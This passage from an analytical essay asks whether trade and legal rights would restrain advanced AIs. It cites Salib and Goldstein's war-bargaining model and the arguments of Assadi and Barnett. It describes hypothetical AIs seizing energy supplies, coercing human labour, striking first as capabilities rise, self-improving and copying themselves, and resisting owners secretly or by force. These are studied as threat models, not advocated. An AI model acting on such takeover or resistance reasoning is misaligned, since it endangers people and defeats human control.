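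An AI can copy itself, so unlike the lawyer, it may be short of computer chips or energy rather than time. Humans don't need advanced chips to live, so an AI short of chips might pay people to maintain its servers and save its computing power for something it valued more. But humans do need energy, and if that were the scarce resource, the AI would do the work itself more efficiently. Salib and Goldstein write that its incentive would then be to take the world's power supply and let humans "starve in the dark". Farmland would raise the same problem if AIs wanted it for solar panels, whereas the accountant is safe partly because the lawyer cannot take her food.

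Even if human labour kept its value, AIs might force humans to work instead of paying them. In the model, AIs can only trade with humans or attack them. But slaveholders forced people to work, and the South African mines depended on black workers for decades without raising their real wages. Comparative advantage gives the strong a reason to keep the weak alive and working, but wages and rights depended on whether the workers could refuse.

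Assadi's argument avoids this problem because it would protect even humans who did no work. But it holds only if AIs fear one another, and they could lose that fear even while human labour was still useful.

### Shifts in power

Trade also has to survive changes in the balance of strength. In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, Goldstein uses the standard bargaining model of war. Two sides compete for resources worth 1, and war destroys a fraction of them, say 0.2. If each side has an even chance of winning, each expects 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4 from fighting. Both sides would do better with any split that gives each more than 0.4, so something else must explain why wars happen.

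One explanation is that a rising power cannot credibly promise to keep today's terms. Suppose AIs have a 30 per cent chance of winning a war now and will have an 80 per cent chance later, and that war destroys a fifth of what is at stake. Humans could expect 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.56 of the total from fighting today. Later, the AIs could expect 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64 from fighting, so they would refuse any deal that left humans more than 0.36. If humans foresee this, they may prefer to fight now, and AIs that expect this may strike first. Goldstein thinks AIs are especially prone to such shifts in power because their abilities grow with more data and computing power, sometimes in sudden jumps, and because they may improve themselves.

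Salib and Goldstein would therefore deny AIs any right to improve themselves, copy themselves freely, or keep their workings private. This might slow the shift, but a company that wanted a better AI could still build one. Goldstein suggests capping increases in capability, which would also bind companies.

A property rule that covers only AIs could arise gradually and without a war. As human strength and wealth shrank relative to the AIs', fewer AIs would need human support against stronger ones, and humans could add less to any alliance. In the example with four tiers, humans would need nearly a fifth of the AIs' strength to tip the balance. If they fell to a twentieth, even the weaker tiers might stop counting on them.

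### AIs as the excluded

For now, humans have rights and AIs have none. Matthew Barnett, a co-founder of the AI company Mechanize, argued in *Consider granting AIs freedom* (2024) that this could become unjust and dangerous. On this view, humans could become the Herrenvolk, with AIs as their slaves. He thinks that if advanced AIs have preferences of their own, people should consider letting them own property, make contracts and choose their work, as well as protecting them from suffering. AIs with no lawful way to pursue their goals, he argues, would have a reason to pursue them secretly or by force.

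Nobody knows whether AIs have interests that matter morally, as slaves plainly did, and the comparison depends on this. Salib and Goldstein try to avoid the question by asking only how AIs would behave, since an AI with goals may resist its owner whether or not it can suffer. But if AIs can suffer, a policy designed only for human safety might treat them badly. Salib and Goldstein take no firm view on whether AIs should vote, and the rights they favour would give AIs something like the standing of the metics in Athens, who could trade and go to court but had no say in the law.

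Assadi argues that if the law treats every AI as property, all AIs have the same grievance against all humans, and "AIs against humans" becomes an obvious way to divide the world. He points to slave revolts that ended in indiscriminate killing, as when Jean-Jacques Dessalines ordered the massacre of the French in Haiti in 1804. An AI that owned shares in a company run by humans, and owed money to another AI, would have less reason to divide the world that way. Assadi's case for human property therefore depends on humans first giving up their own Herrenvolk arrangement, in which AIs are property.

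William Porter defended the Cape's franchise on similar grounds, arguing that voting was a safer outlet than rebellion, but later governments took the vote away from black people. AIs that had learned history from human writing would know this, and might not trust rights that humans could withdraw.
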